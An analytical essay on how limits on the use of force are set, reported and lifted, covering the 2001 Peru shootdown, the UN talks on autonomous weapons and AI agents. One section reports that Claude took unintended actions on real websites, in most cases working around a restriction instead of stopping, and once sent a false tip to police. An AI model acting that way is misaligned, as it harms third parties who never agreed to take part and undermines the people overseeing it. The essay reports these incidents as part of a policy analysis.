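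The exception protected American officials and foreign crews from liability if the president had first determined that drug trafficking posed an extraordinary threat to the foreign country's national security and that the country had appropriate procedures to prevent innocent deaths. At a minimum, these procedures had to include effective means of identifying and warning an aircraft before anyone used force against it. President Clinton made the determination for Peru in December 1994.

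On 20 April 2001 a surveillance aircraft working for the CIA detected a small floatplane over the Peruvian Amazon and reported it to Peru's air force as a possible smuggler. The floatplane belonged to American missionaries. A Peruvian fighter opened fire, killing Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter, Charity, and wounding the pilot, who managed to land on the river. Bowers's husband and son survived.

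That August, a joint American and Peruvian inquiry reported that the two countries had let their safety procedures become shorter and less detailed over the years, and that language problems and congested radio channels had hampered the crews. The missionaries' pilot did not hear the warnings the Peruvians broadcast. The Americans in the surveillance aircraft doubted that the floatplane was a smuggler's but did not get the Peruvians to stop in time.

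The CIA's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the failures went back years. In many earlier shootdowns, the fighter had fired within two or three minutes of sighting the aircraft, without identifying it properly or giving the required warnings. CIA officers had known about such violations. After the missionaries' deaths, agency officers described the attack as a single mistake in a well-run programme, which the inspector general found untrue. This resembles Snook's practical drift, except that people who saw the drift assured outsiders it was not happening.

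The legal requirement for safeguards was more than six years old when Bowers died. It had two weaknesses. The president's determination had no expiry date, and the president and Congress depended on the agency running the programme to tell them whether crews followed the procedures.

The United States suspended the interception programme in Peru and Colombia after the shootdown, and Congress amended the law in December 2001. An interception now requires the president to have certified the safeguards to Congress within the previous 12 months. The president must also send Congress an unclassified report each year on the help given and the procedures in place, with a classified annex if necessary. In August 2003, President George W. Bush allowed the programme to resume in Colombia but not in Peru. The resumed programme was under the State Department and had added safety monitors.

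A commander's order with no end date lasts until someone lifts it, perhaps without telling anyone outside the chain of command. Under the amended law, officials who help with interceptions lose their legal protection if the president does not certify the safeguards again each year, so they have a personal reason to insist on the certification.

The new safeguards may have made the programme less effective, but the effect is hard to measure. In a 2005 review of the Colombian programme, GAO found that aircrews had located only 48 of about 390 suspicious aircraft they pursued between October 2003 and July 2005. It could not tell how much the programme had reduced trafficking. Most of the suspicious aircraft got away because crews never found them, so extra checks before firing can explain few of the escapes.

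The law restricts only American help, so another country can still use its own radars to shoot down aircraft, although it may then lose American data. In 2012 the United States stopped sharing radar data with Honduras after the Honduran air force shot down two suspected smuggling aircraft. A family flying over the Amazon also cannot check whether a fighter pilot will follow a certified procedure. The American government later paid about $8 million to the surviving missionaries and the Bowers family, which is more recourse than most victims of mistaken attacks get.

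### The draft rules at the United Nations

A treaty could give third parties a published rule that no commander could lift. Governments have discussed one on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted "elements" of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding.

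The draft that reached the last session, in late August 2026, contained many of the limits that commanders impose after accidents. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), states would restrict the scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, and there would be a way to deactivate it. Only a person could change its targets and the terms of its mission, so the weapon could not loosen its own limits.

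The draft had already lost some protection by then. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that earlier versions had allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. That limit would have ruled out the petrol station even if the Ukrainian army had been using its fuel. The ICRC wanted it back, together with a ban on autonomous attacks on people.

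The chair, a Dutch ambassador, also cut a much-disputed paragraph during the last week. Austria identified it as the one on manufacturing, which in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) contained an instruction to states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, the chair explains that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

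### What the final day removed

The largest cuts came on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which retells a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats revised the text for nearly 15 hours after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision that a person review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

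It is unclear which targets that last provision covered. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, another retelling of the Post's report, says it covered only "certain" targets. If it covered all targets, it would have ruled out automatic fire against a missile barrage. If it covered only buildings and other fixed targets, it would have restricted armed forces very little, since they usually have time to check those.

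The group adopted the report by consensus that night. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the report still describes human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the law, and still restricts weapons that cannot comply. But the text no longer mentions design and development, explainability or traceability. The loss of traceability may be the most serious for third parties, because if a target review fails to prevent a mistake, the victims' families depend on records of what the weapon detected and who set its limits.

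The following week, France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change the terms of its own mission were also missing. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting that prepared for the November conference.

The definition survived in a fairly broad form. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair says it depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is covered if the people planning the attack give it only a category of target and it selects the objects itself, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles. On that reading, the definition would probably cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, although Russia could argue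 that the drone's operators had picked out the objects at one station as a specific group.

### The reasons for and against

The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the Post's questions, so neither has publicly explained the removal of the target review. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how people control them. The American delegation said it wanted the text to describe the law accurately and clearly mark anything that was not already law. It also wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified weapon.

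The American point about accuracy is fair, because the members have joined different treaties. Turkey put on record that it has not joined the 1977 protocol that several of the provisions draw on. It also stated that human control need not mean constant direct control, and that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data. But since the document was not binding, the drafters could have kept the target review and still been accurate by labelling it a recommendation.

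Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the United States also formally approached at least six countries about the draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted a consensus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* adds that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment in particular, and that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

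Supporters of a treaty answer that national guidelines are the problem. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" and said another round of discussion would settle nothing. Their argument is the stronger one for third parties. A neutral ship in a strait may pass the weapons of four or five countries in a day, and its captain cannot plan around secret rules that differ from one warship to the next. India and the United States suggested that states exchange information about how they apply the law. This would help governments, but the information would not necessarily reach the captain.

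### The November conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says that Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day. Diplomats said the Americans were unwilling to commit to a treaty but willing to look for a compromise.

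The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The group may recommend a binding protocol but is not required to. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

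Nakamitsu also complained, though this got less attention, that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the convention's existing rules. Even a strong new protocol would do less for civilians if members never checked whether anybody followed it.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument. South Africa wants a treaty but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because rival forums could deepen divisions. A treaty without Russia would not bind the force that attacked Zaporizhzhia, but it could bind many of the countries that buy such drones and make it harder for the others to present using them as normal.

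Until at least 2028, third parties will depend mainly on the existing law of war and on whatever limits each country sets for itself.

### AI agents on other people's websites

Companies that test AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself, face a similar problem, though no weapons are involved. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

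In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The suspension resembles a military halt. It applied to every internal evaluation, including those that had caused no trouble, which is sensible when nobody knows which test will go wrong next. It is also a limit of place, since it keeps the model away from live websites but lets the tests continue. Like a commander's order, it had a boundary that outsiders might overlook, because it covered only evaluations and some of the incidents had happened during Anthropic's other internal use of its models.

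But Anthropic could wait with less risk than an air-defence unit. A battery that stops firing may leave a port open to attack that night, whereas a company that takes its tests offline gets slower or less realistic results. It can build copies of websites and let the model make its mistakes there. Competitors may gain some ground during the suspension, which creates pressure to lift it early. Even so, the case for halting first and investigating afterwards is much stronger for such tests than for air defence.

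The websites' owners had not agreed to take part in a test. A soldier at least knows that a battery is nearby, but the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect that a tip came from an AI company's evaluation. A false tip also leaves no wreckage to examine, so the police depended on Anthropic to notice, trace and disclose the incident.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe this as a gap in legal attribution. Current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that ties each agent to a person or company and allows the agent's authority to be revoked. They also argue that a company is not excused by failing to foresee exactly what its agent would do, because courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

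An outsider with a legal claim has some leverage over a company. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Courts are less open to people harmed in war. American law, for example, bars damages claims against the government arising from its forces' combatant activities in wartime. Civilians near a battery have fewer ways to obtain redress than website owners do, so they need published limits even more.

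### Publishing a limit without helping the enemy

Commanders have a good reason to keep their orders secret, because an enemy who knows exactly what a crew may not shoot at can imitate it. But third parties don't need every detail of an order, and the details they need most are often the least useful to an enemy.

| Detail of the limit | Who should have it | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| The areas and kinds of object it protects | The public, if people can act on it | An enemy may hide among them |
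| How to be recognised, such as a route, a marking or a radio channel | Civilians, aid organisations and shipping | An enemy may copy the signal |
| Confidence thresholds and the signs that crews look for | Allies and inspectors only | An enemy could stay just below the threshold |
| When the limit ends and who can lift it | The public | An enemy may wait for the date |

Armed forces already warn ships and aircraft about dangerous areas, and they could publish a post-incident limit the same way. For example, a notice for the Strait of Hormuz could give ships the route to follow, the radio channel to monitor, and the hour when the arrangement ends.

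### Reporting what went wrong

People outside the chain of command can rely on a published limit only if they can see whether crews follow it. Within two days, Central Command attributed the loss of the F-16 to another American aircraft, which shows that a force can disclose basic facts quickly. But the Pentagon has not published its investigation of the school strike in Minab. In the Peru case, seven years passed before the CIA's inspector general established how often crews had ignored the procedures.

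The deadline used in civil aviation could work for mistaken attacks. Under international rules, investigators of civil aircraft accidents send out a preliminary report within 30 days and complete the analysis later. A similar report on a mistaken attack could state which limit was in force, whether the crew followed it, and what the weapon's settings were. Someone outside the unit would have to write it, because the people running the Peruvian programme had a strong incentive to describe the missionaries' deaths as an exception.

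The reports should include near misses. Mistaken shootdowns are so rare that a fall from one in a month to none proves almost nothing. If crews also reported the times they nearly fired at friendly forces, a fall from 20 to five would be much better evidence that a limit was working. Commanders would have to protect the people who reported, or the number would fall because crews stopped reporting.

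Public databases cannot fill the gap by themselves, because those that rely on news reports will either repeat the reports' uncertainties or omit them. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, omits them by calling the Zaporizhzhia strike one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind. The evidence came from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Russia has confirmed nothing.

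### Who may lift the limit

An order limiting the use of force should name the person who may lift it. That person should not be the officer whose operations the limit slows down, because that officer sees it get in the way every day and hardly ever sees it help. The American law on drug interceptions gives the task to the president, which works for a programme that can wait for a signature but not for a battery under attack.

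For a battery, the order could name a duty officer at the air defence headquarters. During a missile attack, that officer could lift the limit at once, recording the reason, and the limit would return after two hours unless the officer lifted it again. If the link to headquarters failed, the battery commander could do the same for ten minutes. On an autonomous weapon, the software could restore the old settings when the time ran out and log every change. The headquarters would send the log to its allies the next morning and publish how many times anyone had lifted the limit. If the number reached 20 in a month, shipping companies would know not to rely on the limit.
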